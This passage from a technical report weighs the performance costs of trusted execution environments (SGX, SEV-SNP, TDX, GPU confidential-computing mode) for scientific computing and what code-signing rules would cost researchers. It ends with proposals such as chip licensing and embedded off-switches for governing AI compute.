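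Reading from disk also slowed down. The genetics tool searched a database of about 245 GB, and on a server with 64 GB of memory it had to keep fetching data from disk through the virtual machine. On a server with 1 TB, the database fitted in memory and the slowdown disappeared.

Intel SGX slowed programs far more, making them take 1.2 to 126 times as long. It had only about 100 MB of protected memory, while most of the programs needed hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes, so the processor kept moving data in and out of it. The 126-fold slowdown occurred because the shortest-path program printed progress messages, and its six threads had to leave the enclave to coordinate each one. With a single thread, the slowdown was 20-fold.

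Intel has since raised the limit on protected memory to as much as 1 TB. *Analyzing the Performance Impact of HPC Workloads with Gramine+SGX* (Miwa and Matsuo, 2023) repeated many of the same tests on a newer Xeon processor with 32 GB of protected memory and found that programs took 1.5 times as long on average and 4.4 times at worst. *Secure Generic Remote Workflow* (Brescia and Aldinucci, 2024) found slowdowns of 1.4 to 1.8 times for two workflows under SGX, one of which processed DNA data. The 126-fold figure is therefore out of date, but SGX still looks expensive for a centre that pays for every hour of computing.

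### Current processors

Misono and colleagues measured SEV-SNP and TDX on recent server processors, using an ordinary virtual machine as the baseline, so their results exclude the slowdown from virtualisation itself.

Memory encryption had a fairly small effect on memory performance. Peak memory bandwidth fell by about 3% on average with SEV-SNP and 8% with TDX, and each fetch from memory took about 16 nanoseconds longer.

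Confidential virtual machines also add a one-off delay, because they have to formally accept each piece of memory before using it. Filling 32 GB for the first time took 28.1 seconds with SEV-SNP and 17.6 seconds without it. The second time, the difference was less than 5%. If the delay grew in proportion to memory, a machine with 768 GB would need about four extra minutes. That would be trivial for a week-long simulation but a nuisance for a centre that starts a new virtual machine for every ten-minute job.

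Waiting threads caused much larger slowdowns than encryption did. A thread that finishes its share of a step early can either sleep until the others catch up or keep checking whether they have finished. Putting a virtual processor to sleep hands control to the host, which is slow in a confidential virtual machine. A simple request to the host took 3.9 microseconds instead of 1.1 on the AMD server, and 12.1 instead of 1.8 on the Intel one.

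When waiting threads slept, the NAS benchmarks took an average of 41% longer with SEV-SNP and 73% longer with TDX. When waiting threads instead kept checking whether they could continue, the average slowdowns fell to 12.2% and 5.9%. The table gives the times for the benchmark with the largest slowdown, which calculates on an irregular mesh that changes during the run.

| Processor and waiting method | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine | Added time |
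|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, threads sleep | 81.7 s | 143.3 s | 75% |
| AMD, threads keep checking | 7.6 s | 8.7 s | 14% |
| Intel, threads sleep | 16.0 s | 85.1 s | 431% |
| Intel, threads keep checking | 11.1 s | 11.7 s | 5% |

On the AMD server, letting threads sleep made the benchmark take more than ten times as long even without protection, so a careful programmer would already have avoided it. Having threads check constantly instead keeps the processors fully busy. This is a drawback for a cloud company that shares processors among customers, but it matters less on a supercomputer, which normally gives whole processors to one job.

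Individual benchmarks also differed from the averages. One benchmark on the AMD server still took 46% longer with protection when its threads kept checking, while another that does almost pure arithmetic took the same time with or without it, to within a tenth of a second.

*CONFBENCH* (De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues) also compared confidential virtual machines with ordinary ones. It found that TDX was more efficient overall, especially for computation, but that SEV-SNP had less overhead when reading and writing data. The tests covered databases, image classification and basic system operations, so they are only indirect evidence about simulations. The team's experience with firmware may be more useful to a centre. TDX was consistently slow at first, for no clear reason, until an Intel firmware update made programs run up to ten times as fast. Any results published before the update would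 have reflected a firmware fault that was hard to detect.

### The RAMSES supercomputer

The best evidence from a working scientific centre comes from RAMSES, at the University of Cologne. According to the university's *Technical Details*, it has 164 nodes, most with two AMD processors and 192 cores, and specialises in storing and processing life-science data securely. A human genome can reveal inherited disease risks for a person and their relatives, so a hospital has good reason to want genomic data protected even from a centre's own administrators.

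In *Evaluating Trusted Execution Environment Performance for Genome Sequence Alignment*, Keßler, Nieroda and colleagues (2025) ran programs on RAMSES in three settings: with no protection, with AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME), and with SEV added. SME encrypts the whole machine's memory with a single key, while SEV gives each virtual machine its own key and prevents the host from reading that machine's memory. They ran each test ten times, using 32 to 168 threads.

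A standard test measured memory bandwidth of 443 GB per second without protection. SME alone reduced it only slightly, but SME with SEV cut it by 55.4%, to about 198 GB per second. The NAS benchmarks slowed a lot when limited by memory but only a little when limited by arithmetic.

Keßler and colleagues also tested a real scientific job, genome alignment, which matches millions of short DNA fragments to their places in a reference genome. They report an overhead of 10.4% with SME and 20.9% with SME and SEV together. They call this adequate, and it probably is for a hospital that could not otherwise use the machine. But if every job on RAMSES slowed by 20.9%, its 164 nodes would do the work of about 136.

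Memory placement is a plausible cause of this surprisingly large loss of bandwidth. Each processor in a RAMSES node has its own memory, so a virtual machine with all its data beside one processor could lose about half of the node's bandwidth, much as in the tests from 2020. Encryption alone cannot explain the loss, because SME also encrypts all the memory and had very little overhead. Misono and colleagues measured a loss of only about 3% on the single-socket version of the same AMD processor. If memory placement is the cause, changing one setting at launch might recover most of the lost bandwidth.

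### From lost bandwidth to lost time

A simple model shows how a 55.4% loss of bandwidth can lead to a slowdown of only 20.9%. Let *f* be the share of the normal run time that is limited by memory bandwidth. With protection, bandwidth is 44.6% of normal, so this part takes 1 ÷ 0.446 = 2.24 times as long. The rest takes as long as before:

slowdown = (1 − *f*) + 2.24*f* = 1 + 1.24*f*

Genome alignment slowed by a factor of 1.209, so *f* = 0.209 ÷ 1.24, or about 0.17. The job behaves as if memory bandwidth limited it for a sixth of its running time. A program with *f* = 0.5 would take 62% longer, and one that never waited for memory would not slow down.

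The model assumes that the alignment program loses as much bandwidth as the bandwidth test did, that the processor does not calculate while it waits for memory, and that nothing else slows the job. The last assumption is doubtful because SME barely reduced bandwidth but still added 10.4% to the run time. According to the abstract by Keßler and colleagues, the SME setting also ran in a virtual machine, so virtualisation may explain part of the slowdown.

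Using the SME run as the baseline removes most of these other overheads. Adding SEV then made the job 1.209 ÷ 1.104 = 1.095 times as long, which gives an *f* of about 0.08. The true share could therefore be half the simple estimate. A centre could predict the slowdown of its own programs better by measuring a few of them than by relying on one value of *f*.

### Codes that run on many machines

Everything so far concerns a single machine. RAMSES can run unprotected jobs across several nodes, because a fast network connects them. But in November 2025, Keßler and colleagues said that the system did not yet support trusted execution environments across nodes, so a researcher with sensitive data had to fit the job into one node. Multi-node support would need an encrypted version of MPI (the Message Passing Interface), the standard way for scientific programs to exchange data between machines.

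The hardware protects data only inside the machine, so software has to encrypt each message before it leaves and decrypt it on arrival. The processor also has to copy every message through a staging area, as it does with data for a GPU.

The copying alone can slow data transfers considerably. In a test by Misono and colleagues on the Intel server, TDX cut network throughput from 302 to 120 gigabits per second. An ordinary virtual machine forced to use a staging area reached 130, so the copying caused nearly all of the loss. On the AMD server, which ran at lower speeds, SEV-SNP reduced throughput by 21%. These tests sent data only between a virtual machine and its own host, not over a real network.

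Encryption takes processor time. *CryptMPI* (2020), which describes an encrypted MPI library, warns that data-centre networks are now so fast that encryption can add very significant overhead. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a recent Intel processor could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second. RAMSES's network carries up to 12.5 GB per second, so at full speed such a core would spend about 90% of its time encrypting. A network four times as fast would occupy almost four cores at each end. That is about 2% of a 192-core node, so the overhead is small if the software can divide the encryption among several cores.

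Only one published experiment seems to have measured a scientific code running inside trusted execution environments across several machines. In *MPI-SGX*, a poster at the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025, Shimojima, Yamaki and colleagues connected SGX enclaves with an encrypted MPI library. Messages took 6.6 times as long to arrive as without protection, and bandwidth fell by up to 49%. The researchers also ran LULESH, a small program that imitates a shock-wave simulation, and found that it slowed down less as the problem got larger.

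Larger problems slow down proportionally less because calculation grows faster than communication. Doubling each side of a three-dimensional grid gives each machine eight times as many boxes to calculate but only four times as many edge values to send. Suppose each step normally takes 1.2 milliseconds, with 1 millisecond of calculation and 20 messages, sent one after another, of 10 microseconds each. If each message takes 6.6 times as long, the step takes 2.32 milliseconds, or 93% longer. With 10 milliseconds of calculation and the same number of messages, the step takes only 11% longer.

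Scientists often use more machines to finish the same problem sooner, which gives each machine less to calculate between messages. Protected communication would therefore most slow the runs that use many machines to save time, and might limit how many machines are worth using.

The poster is weak evidence of how a modern supercomputer would perform. Its tests ran over 10-gigabit Ethernet, which has a tenth of the bandwidth of RAMSES's network, and most centres would not choose SGX today. The library also attests every machine at the start of a run and at intervals during it, and stops the whole job if any machine fails a check. On thousands of nodes, one false alarm could interrupt a very expensive calculation.

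Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a scientific code running across several SEV-SNP or TDX virtual machines. Akram, Akella and colleagues listed scaling across nodes as a basic requirement for scientific computing, and judging by the public evidence, it is still the least tested of their requirements.

### GPUs in different machines

Many of the largest simulations now run on GPUs. Within one machine, CC mode should affect them much as it affects AI jobs. Simulations that span several machines face an additional obstacle.

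Supercomputers normally let the network card read and write GPU memory directly, a feature that Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocks it completely, so data has to take a detour through the CPUs:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a staging area in its machine's ordinary memory.
2. The CPU decrypts the data inside the confidential virtual machine.
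3. The CPU encrypts the data again for the network and puts it where the network card can read it.
4. The network card sends the data to the other machine.
5. The receiving CPU decrypts the data, encrypts it for its own GPU and places it in another staging area, from which the GPU fetches it.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this detour adds, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The encrypted link to each B200 GPU carried about 10 GB per second, and using more CPU threads did not make it faster. On a network as fast as RAMSES's, sending 1 GB directly would take 0.08 seconds. The detour would add 0.1 seconds at each end, for a total of 0.28 seconds. Good software could overlap the stages and bring the total close to 0.1 seconds, not much slower than the direct route.

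On a network four times as fast, the direct route would take 0.02 seconds, but the detour would still take at least 0.1 seconds because the encrypted link to the GPU would limit its speed. Protection would then make large transfers at least five times slower.

Encryption may slow small messages more than large ones. Asad and Grunseid found that setting up encryption for even a tiny transfer between a CPU and a GPU takes 3 to 6 microseconds. A message that crosses such a link at both ends would be delayed by 6 to 12 microseconds, while a good supercomputer network can deliver a small message in one or two.

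A standard called TDISP (the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) could remove most of the detour. It works roughly like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine asks a device, such as a GPU or network card, to attest its identity and firmware.
2. If the virtual machine accepts the result, the two sides agree on keys, and the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them over PCIe.
3. The CPU then lets the device read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging area.

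If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, they could again exchange data directly, this time inside the protected area. AMD's version is called SEV-TIO, and Intel's is called TDX Connect. The processors that Misono and colleagues tested do not support TDISP, so a centre with machines of that generation would have to replace them to benefit. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid still described it as a future direction, because the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet available for their system.

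TDISP protects data only inside each machine, so something else would have to encrypt messages between machines. The network card is the obvious candidate because it could do this without using the CPU. The card would then handle unencrypted scientific data, so a verifier would also have to check and trust its firmware.

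## What would scientists lose if only approved code could run?

Scientists who use supercomputers often write or modify their own software. A rule that only approved code may run would therefore burden them in ways that speed tests don't measure.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, including an allowlist, which lets a machine run only listed programs. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) adapts 60 of these controls to supercomputers. In the draft version, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) advise that where users bring, develop or compile software, "it may be impractical to maintain a list of explicitly allowed software", because somebody would have to update it continuously. How practical a list is depends on what the machine is for. A weather service that runs the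 same model every six hours could probably keep one.

In another concession, the draft limits integrity checks to firmware, system software and system information, which leaves out the programs that users install. It also concedes that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may not be practical yet, and suggests private networks for the messages between nodes instead. A private network hides the messages from outsiders but not from the machine's operator, so it would not be enough for a hospital that wanted to hide its data from both.

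The draft relies mainly on isolation instead of an allowlist. Users' programs run without special privileges, and only on the login and compute nodes, away from the servers that manage the machine and store its data.

Centres have reasons to want more control. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, list programs unrelated to a centre's mission as a threat to its compute nodes. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, cite reports of people mining cryptocurrency on supercomputers. An allowlist would at least stop an intruder from running a ready-made mining program they had copied in.

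### A researcher's day

Suppose a climate scientist wants to improve how a model represents clouds. The table shows a typical day's work and where a strict rule would require a signature.

| Step | New code | Signature needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the model's source code | Text only | No |
| Prepare the build | Small test programs that check what the machine supports | Yes, for each one |
| Compile the model | An executable program | Yes |
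| Run a short test, find a bug and fix it | Another executable | Yes |
| Profile the model to see which parts are slow | A library that the profiler loads into the model | Yes, for the library |
| Try a different compiler setting | Another executable | Yes |
| Plot the results | A Python script | Yes, if the rule covers scripts |

A scientist may repeat the middle steps many times in a day. With 20 new versions and a 15-minute wait for each signature, the waiting alone would take five hours. If a person had to review every version and each review took one working day, the 20 versions would take about a month.

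Scientists also recompile working programs. According to the 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues, users regularly do this to make their software faster or to keep up with changes in other software, and they often know best how to tune it for a particular machine. A scientist limited to an older approved version could lose speed even if checking the signature took no time.

Signature checks need to cover shared libraries as well as the main program, because most programs load such libraries when they start. On LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, Jakobsche and colleagues found the standard command shell, bash, running with three different sets of libraries. A check of the bash file alone would have identified all three as the same program.

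### Interpreters, packages and containers

A centre would face an awkward choice over Python. It could approve the interpreter and accept any script, require a signature on each script, or ban Python. Under the first option, attestation would verify the interpreter but not the scripts it runs. Many scientists would find a ban intolerable.

The burden of signing scripts would vary a lot between users. In the LUMI data, one version of Python ran 30 times with 27 different scripts, so nearly every run would have needed a new signature. Two other versions ran more than 23,000 times with only 11 scripts between them. Scientists also type Python commands interactively, which leaves no finished file to sign.

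Programs that compile new code as they run are harder still, because nobody can sign a GPU kernel that does not exist yet. The centre could trust everything an approved compiler produces, but the compiler will translate whatever code the user gives it. Scientists could sometimes compile all the kernels in advance, but then they could not generate new ones to suit the data.

Package managers install software along with everything it depends on, which multiplies the number of files. According to Guo and colleagues' 2024 guide, HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, has seven dependencies, and rminer, a data-mining package, has 150. Conda, a popular package manager, mostly downloads ready-made programs, so a publisher could sign each one once for everybody. Spack, another package manager, usually compiles packages on the centre's own machine with the options the user chooses. So two people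 who install the same version can end up with different files, and the publisher cannot sign them all in advance.

Some control over packages would be useful. Jakobsche and colleagues describe attackers who register package names that AI models tend to invent. A scientist who follows an AI model's instructions may then install malware. Signatures alone would not prevent this, because the attacker can sign the package too, so someone has to decide which publishers to trust.

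A single signature on a container could cover all 150 of rminer's dependencies, but any update to the container would require a new signature. Scientists like containers partly because they can install what they need without changing the host system, and an approval step would make that less convenient.

### How many programs would need a signature?

No centre appears to have published how many signatures it would need, but data from program-tracking software allow a rough estimate.

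The highest figures come from counting every time someone builds a program. Agrawal (2016), in *Extending Capability and Implementing a Web Interface*, a master's thesis at the University of Tennessee, reports the number of compilations on supercomputers in 2011 as about 19,000 on Rosa, 84,000 on Kraken and 260,000 on Jaguar, then one of the largest machines in the United States. Jaguar averaged 713 a day.

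A computer could easily sign 713 files a day, but reviewing all 260,000 files a year at ten minutes each would take about 43,000 hours, or the full working time of roughly 24 people. Ten minutes is far too short to understand a large change to a climate model.

Some users build programs far more often than average. On Darter, another machine in Tennessee, one user built a program called "a.out" 19,182 times between 21 and 25 July 2015. That is about one build every 20 seconds, so the user was almost certainly running a script. Requiring a person to approve each build, even just by pressing a button, would have made this work impossible.

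Counts of builds overstate the problem somewhat, since users never run some of the programs they build. Jakobsche and colleagues counted the distinct programs that ran. Twelve volunteers on LUMI loaded a tracking tool between December 2024 and March 2025, and over 86 days they ran about 200 different programs from their own directories. One volunteer ran 175 of these, all versions of the climate model ICON, in 64 jobs.

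LUMI has about 200 active users a month, who would together run about 39 new programs a day if the volunteers were typical. Without the ICON user's 175 versions, the estimate drops to about five. Twelve volunteers are too few to say which estimate is closer, and neither includes Python scripts. Even five reviews a day could keep a small team busy if they had to read scientific code properly.

The rule would hardly affect some scientists. Two of Darter's ten heaviest users in 2015 never compiled anything there. VASP, a program for simulating materials, ran in more than 30,000 jobs on Darter that year and used about 4.5 million processor-hours. Yet the tracking data include only one build using the centre's VASP package. Approving a few popular programs could therefore cover a lot of computing.

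*N10 Workload Analysis*, from NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, shows that 50 codes made up 84% of the centre's workload and more than 600 others made up the remaining 16%. An approved list covering only those 50 codes could need many more than 50 entries, because one name can stand for many different files, as the 175 versions of ICON show, and each file would need its own entry. The less common codes would also include new methods that nobody has had time to approve.

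### Tools that CC mode already disables

Scientists who use Nvidia's confidential computing mode already lose some of the tools they need to develop fast programs, even though the mode lets them run any code.

Programmers often time a GPU kernel by placing a marker before and after it and asking CUDA for the time between the two. Asad and Grunseid found that in CC mode the result can be negative. They explain that the mode restricts fine-grained timers because small differences in timing can leak secrets. Software that tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest may choose the wrong one when timings are unreliable.

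CC mode also stops Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Systems, from tracing kernels on the GPU, since the trace could reveal what is in protected memory. Programmers can still read a timer on the GPU, measure how long the whole job takes, and trace the requests that the CPU sends to the driver. To see the timing of individual submissions, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on a debug mode that slowed the GPU, so they did not use those runs to measure throughput.

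A scientist with access to an unprotected GPU could do most of the profiling there. Profiling there would help with slow arithmetic, but not with the delays that CC mode adds to kernel launches and small copies.

Scientists also lose multicast, which sends the same data to several GPUs at once through the switch that connects them. Programs that use it need another way to send the data.

All these restrictions protect secrets, so a centre that only checked signatures would not need them.

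### The PlayStation 3 clusters

A manufacturer can take away owners' freedom to run their own software after selling them the machine, as Sony did with the PlayStation 3. When the console went on sale in 2006, owners could install Linux on it. It was cheap for its computing power, so some researchers bought consoles and linked them into clusters. Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, used 16 of them to simulate black holes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built its Condor Cluster with about 1,700.

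On 1 April 2010 Sony released a firmware update, version 3.21, that removed the option to install Linux. Sony cited security concerns. A few months earlier, a hacker had announced a way to use Linux to get past the console's protections. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online gaming service and to games that required the new firmware.

The clusters kept working, because they needed neither the games nor the online service. The Air Force unveiled Condor in late 2010, months after the update. The main difficulty was repairing and replacing consoles. A slimmer model that Sony introduced in 2009 had never supported Linux, and a console sent for repair could come back with the new firmware. Console owners brought a class action in the United States, which Sony eventually settled for $3.75 million.

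A supercomputing centre has more bargaining power than someone buying a games console, and it could negotiate a purchase contract that gives it the right to run its own code. Without such a term, a centre that bought chips with a signature check would depend on what the key holder chose to approve, both now and in the future.

### Nouveau and Nvidia's signed firmware

Signed firmware can also restrict people who never wanted to change the firmware. Volunteers and Linux companies developed Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia GPUs, largely by working out how the chips behave. Starting with some of its Maxwell chips in 2014, Nvidia required signatures on firmware that Nouveau's developers could previously write themselves.

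Nvidia later published some of the signed firmware, but not the part that Nouveau needed to raise the GPU's clock speed. The cards stayed at their low startup speed, and Nouveau could display a desktop but use only a fraction of the GPU's performance.

Nvidia's Turing chips, released in 2018, can run much of this management on the GSP, the same processor that manages an H100. In 2022 Nvidia published an open-source version of its kernel driver and released the signed GSP firmware for others to distribute. Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, added initial support for this firmware to Nouveau, which could then run Turing and later cards at much higher speeds. Cards from the generations between the 2014 chips and Turing did not get this speed increase. Linux developers have since begun work on a successor to Nouveau called Nova.

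The effect on science was probably modest, since most scientists who compute on Nvidia GPUs use CUDA with Nvidia's own driver. But developers waited about nine years for a basic function, and they got it because Nvidia released suitable firmware. They still cannot run a modified version of that firmware.

### Three levels of control

The cost to scientists depends mostly on how far up the software the signature requirement goes.

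| What needs a signature | Who has extra work | What scientists can still change | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | Chip makers and driver developers | The operating system and all their own programs | Everything above the firmware |
| Firmware and system image | Also the centre's administrators | All their own programs | What users compute |
| Every program as well | Also every scientist who writes code, and whoever approves it | Only input data and settings, without approval | Anything an approved interpreter or general-purpose program can do |

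Firmware signing is already normal on Nvidia's GPUs, and most scientists never notice it. The developers of Nouveau, an open-source driver for those GPUs, did notice it, and so would researchers who study firmware or want to repair it after the manufacturer stops updating it.

A signed system image mainly affects administrators, and should be manageable where the nodes share one image. The draft by Guo and colleagues similarly notes that where nodes have no disks of their own, a security scan of one copy of the image is enough. Signing would still cause trouble for a small group of users, the computer scientists who develop file systems or network software. They sometimes need to change the kernel, and could not do so on these nodes without a new signature.

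A centre that holds the signing key can approve an urgent security fix at once, but if a regulator or manufacturer holds it, the centre may have to leave a known flaw unpatched while it waits for approval. According to the draft, scientific jobs can also run for longer than a centre normally allows for installing updates. A verifier would then have to accept the old image until those jobs finished, or the centre would have to stop them.

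Requiring a signature on every program is much more burdensome and adds fairly little protection. It would stop malware that arrives as a compiled program, but not malicious scripts run through an approved interpreter. Stopping those would require reviewing scripts or removing interpreters, which are the steps that would harm research most. For a centre that serves many kinds of science, a signed system image with isolation between users looks like the better choice.

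### Automatic signing by the centre

Computing centres could sign programs automatically, so that requiring a signature on every program wouldn't make scientists wait. Many centres already have some of the software this would need. XALT, which tracks what users build and run, replaces the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces into one executable. According to XALT's documentation, its replacement adds a watermark to each executable and records how the user built it. ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, describes the same process in its user instructions.

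A signing system could work in a similar way:

1. The scientist compiles a program as usual.
2. The centre's linker produces the executable, hashes it, and sends the hash to a signing server with the user's name.
3. The server confirms that the user has a valid account, signs the hash and keeps a record.
4. A compute node checks the signature before it runs the program.

The extra delay would probably be too short to notice, since XALT takes less than a hundredth of a second to record a run. Recording every program could overwhelm the system, so XALT lets centres filter what they track. A signing server that kept a record of every build would have to handle the same volume.

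Automatic signing shows who built a program and where, but nobody checks what the program does. It would block a mining program that an intruder copied in, but an intruder with a stolen account could get around this by compiling the program at the centre. Scientists would also need another way to run commercial software and other programs that arrive already compiled.

This kind of signature would be useful to a regulator mainly as a record. It would not stop a program from running, but if an investigation later found that the program had broken a rule, the record would identify the account that built it.

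### Keys held by users

Scientists could instead sign programs with their own keys. A university could certify each researcher's key, and the centre would run anything signed with a certified key. This would work for programs that researchers compile on their own computers, and a team could share a program without asking the centre to approve it again. If someone misused a key, the university could revoke it.

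Researchers have to keep the key somewhere convenient, which weakens the protection. If they keep it in their supercomputer accounts, anyone who steals an account can use the key. A separate device that requires a button press would be safer but impractical for the Darter user, who would have had to press the button 19,182 times in a few days.

User-held keys protect freedom better than the other arrangements because no central approver sees or judges the code. A regulator would dislike them because, without that approver, a company could sign its own program to break a rule.

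### Open partitions

A centre could also set aside some nodes for unsigned code. Scientists would develop and test there, then get the finished program signed before a large run. The climate scientist who went through 20 versions in a day might need a signature only for the last one.

Jobs on 256 nodes or more used about 41% of NERSC's node-hours, so if only those jobs needed signed code, nearly 60% of the computing could run unsigned. With a threshold of 1,024 nodes, 75% could run unsigned. But some bugs appear only when a program runs on many nodes. A scientist chasing one of those would need a signature for each attempted fix, just when delays do the most harm.

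If the purpose were to control AI training, the centre might prefer to restrict its GPUs and leave its ordinary processors open. This would be easy on LUMI, which has separate partitions for the two. But the ICON programs on LUMI loaded libraries for AMD GPUs, which suggests that the user with 175 versions was working on GPU code. The open partition would need some GPUs to be much help to that scientist, and a regulator would then want to limit how many one job could use.

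### Recording programs instead of blocking them

A centre that mainly wants to know what is running could let everything run and keep a record. Jakobsche and colleagues designed SIREN for this. It uses fuzzy hashes, which, unlike the hashes used in attestation, are similar for similar files. Comparing two of them gives a similarity score from 0 to 100.

This helped them identify a program on LUMI whose name gave no clue to its purpose, without making any scientist wait for approval. One known version of ICON scored 100 against it on every measure, including the file itself and the names of its functions. Some other versions scored 0 on the file but 82 on the function names, so the method could recognise a program even after a rebuild had changed most of the file.

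SIREN works best with users who are not trying to hide what they run. It misses programs inside containers and programs that include all their libraries in one file. A user could also rename functions to make a program harder to recognise. These weaknesses matter little to a centre that wants to know which software to support, but a company trying to conceal a forbidden training run could exploit all of them.

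## Could a chip be made to refuse unapproved workloads?

The closest commercial precedent for an AI chip that refuses certain work is a gaming card that Nvidia deliberately made slower at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Nvidia sold it because miners were buying so many gaming cards in early 2021 that gamers struggled to find any.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia announced a limiter on Ethereum mining a week before the GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale (Wuebbling 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card's driver detected specific features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia announced a separate line of cards for professional miners at the same time.

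ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that the card's mining limiter acted only on Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, so miners could switch to other coins. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* warned that even a slight change to Ethereum would probably make the limiter useless.

According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia had promised that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would keep owners from removing the card's limit on Ethereum mining. The limit held for about three weeks. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes Nvidia's admission that it had published software that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the software,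 but copies were already circulating.

Nvidia then revised the limiter for cards shipped from mid-May 2021, as HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* describes. Miners regained full speed on most of the revised cards about a year later, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

Ethereum mining should have been an easy program to recognise. Every miner had to run the same algorithm, because the network rejected any other result, so nobody could disguise the job by changing the calculation. AI training is harder to recognise, because a company can change almost everything about its program and still end up with a useful model. The first failure came from the company that controlled the software, so stronger protection against physical attack would not have prevented it.

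### Licensing the chip

In most proposals for AI chips, the chip checks whether its owner has permission to use it and then runs any program the owner chooses, so it doesn't need to recognise programs.

CNAS set out a general design in January 2024. Every high-performance AI chip for data centres would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date, and that the chip had a current licence where the rules required one. If a check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. Ordinary secure boot may accept an old version with a known flaw if its signature is valid, but this module would force owners to install the corrected version.

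Intel already sells a licence that unlocks hardware, called Intel On Demand, which customers buy to switch on extra features in processors they already have. CNAS suggested starting with a firmware version for chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, and adding stronger hardware in later generations.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the details of a simple firmware version, known as offline licensing. The licence is a small signed file, so the chip does not need a live connection to the regulator. The scheme would work roughly like this:

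1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence.
2. The regulator signs a file that contains this number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in its firmware. It also checks that the file is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
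4. The chip permanently records the licence number, so nobody can use the file again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, it would last:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) = 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

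The chip must record used licences in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If it had 100 bits and used one per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for 100 of them to cover five years. Longer licences mean less work for honest owners, but they let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer. In this design, switching a chip off wastes the rest of its current licence.

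Petrie thought a chip maker could build a first version in three months and deploy one on existing chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes.

RAND, an American research organisation, also studied offline licensing in 2024 as a way to enforce export controls. Ansari describes a version in which a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping. The owner could still copy data off the machine, but a one-day simulation would take 100 days.

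Petrie points out that offline licensing is probably simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip does not have to tell one workload from another. For the same reason, licensing is much easier on scientists than requiring a signature for every program. A climate scientist on a licensed machine could compile and run 20 new versions of a model in a day without asking anyone for approval.

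The regulator gives up a lot in return, because a licensed company could use its chips to train a forbidden model without the licence system detecting it. If an inspector or informant discovered the training, the regulator could refuse to renew the licences, but the company could keep going until its current licences, and any it had saved up, ran out. To guard against stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving attested evidence that a chip has used its old ones.

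### Thousands of switches on one chip

A skilled owner with physical access might defeat a firmware lock by attacking the part of the chip that enforces it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the lock over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them.

Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs and returns it. The block checks the signature using a public key built permanently into the circuit, then adds to its allowance. The block also performs a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data across the chip. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing this job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

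In the main version of the design, the blocks store no secret key. An attacker who opened the chip would find only the public key, which cannot be used to sign licences. To unlock the chip, the attacker would have to alter thousands of tiny circuits without damaging the working parts beside them.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

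Running the licensing service would be harder. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign files at this rate, but a long outage of the service would stop every chip that depended on it. Each block's allowance also returns to zero when the power goes off, so a supercomputer could not restart after a power cut until it had received new licences.

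Nobody has published a demonstration of a working chip with these blocks. The design uses standard circuit parts, but a manufacturer would have to build them into a new generation of chips, and owners would take years to replace their old ones.

### Limiting how chips connect

Another of RAND's proposals restricts the connections between chips. In a "fixed set", a manufacturer or regulator authorises a group of chips to communicate at high speed, and traffic that leaves the group has to use a slow link. The owner can run any program, but cannot combine several groups into one large training cluster. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which chips check each other's cryptographic identities and only a trusted authority can raise the number of chips allowed to connect.

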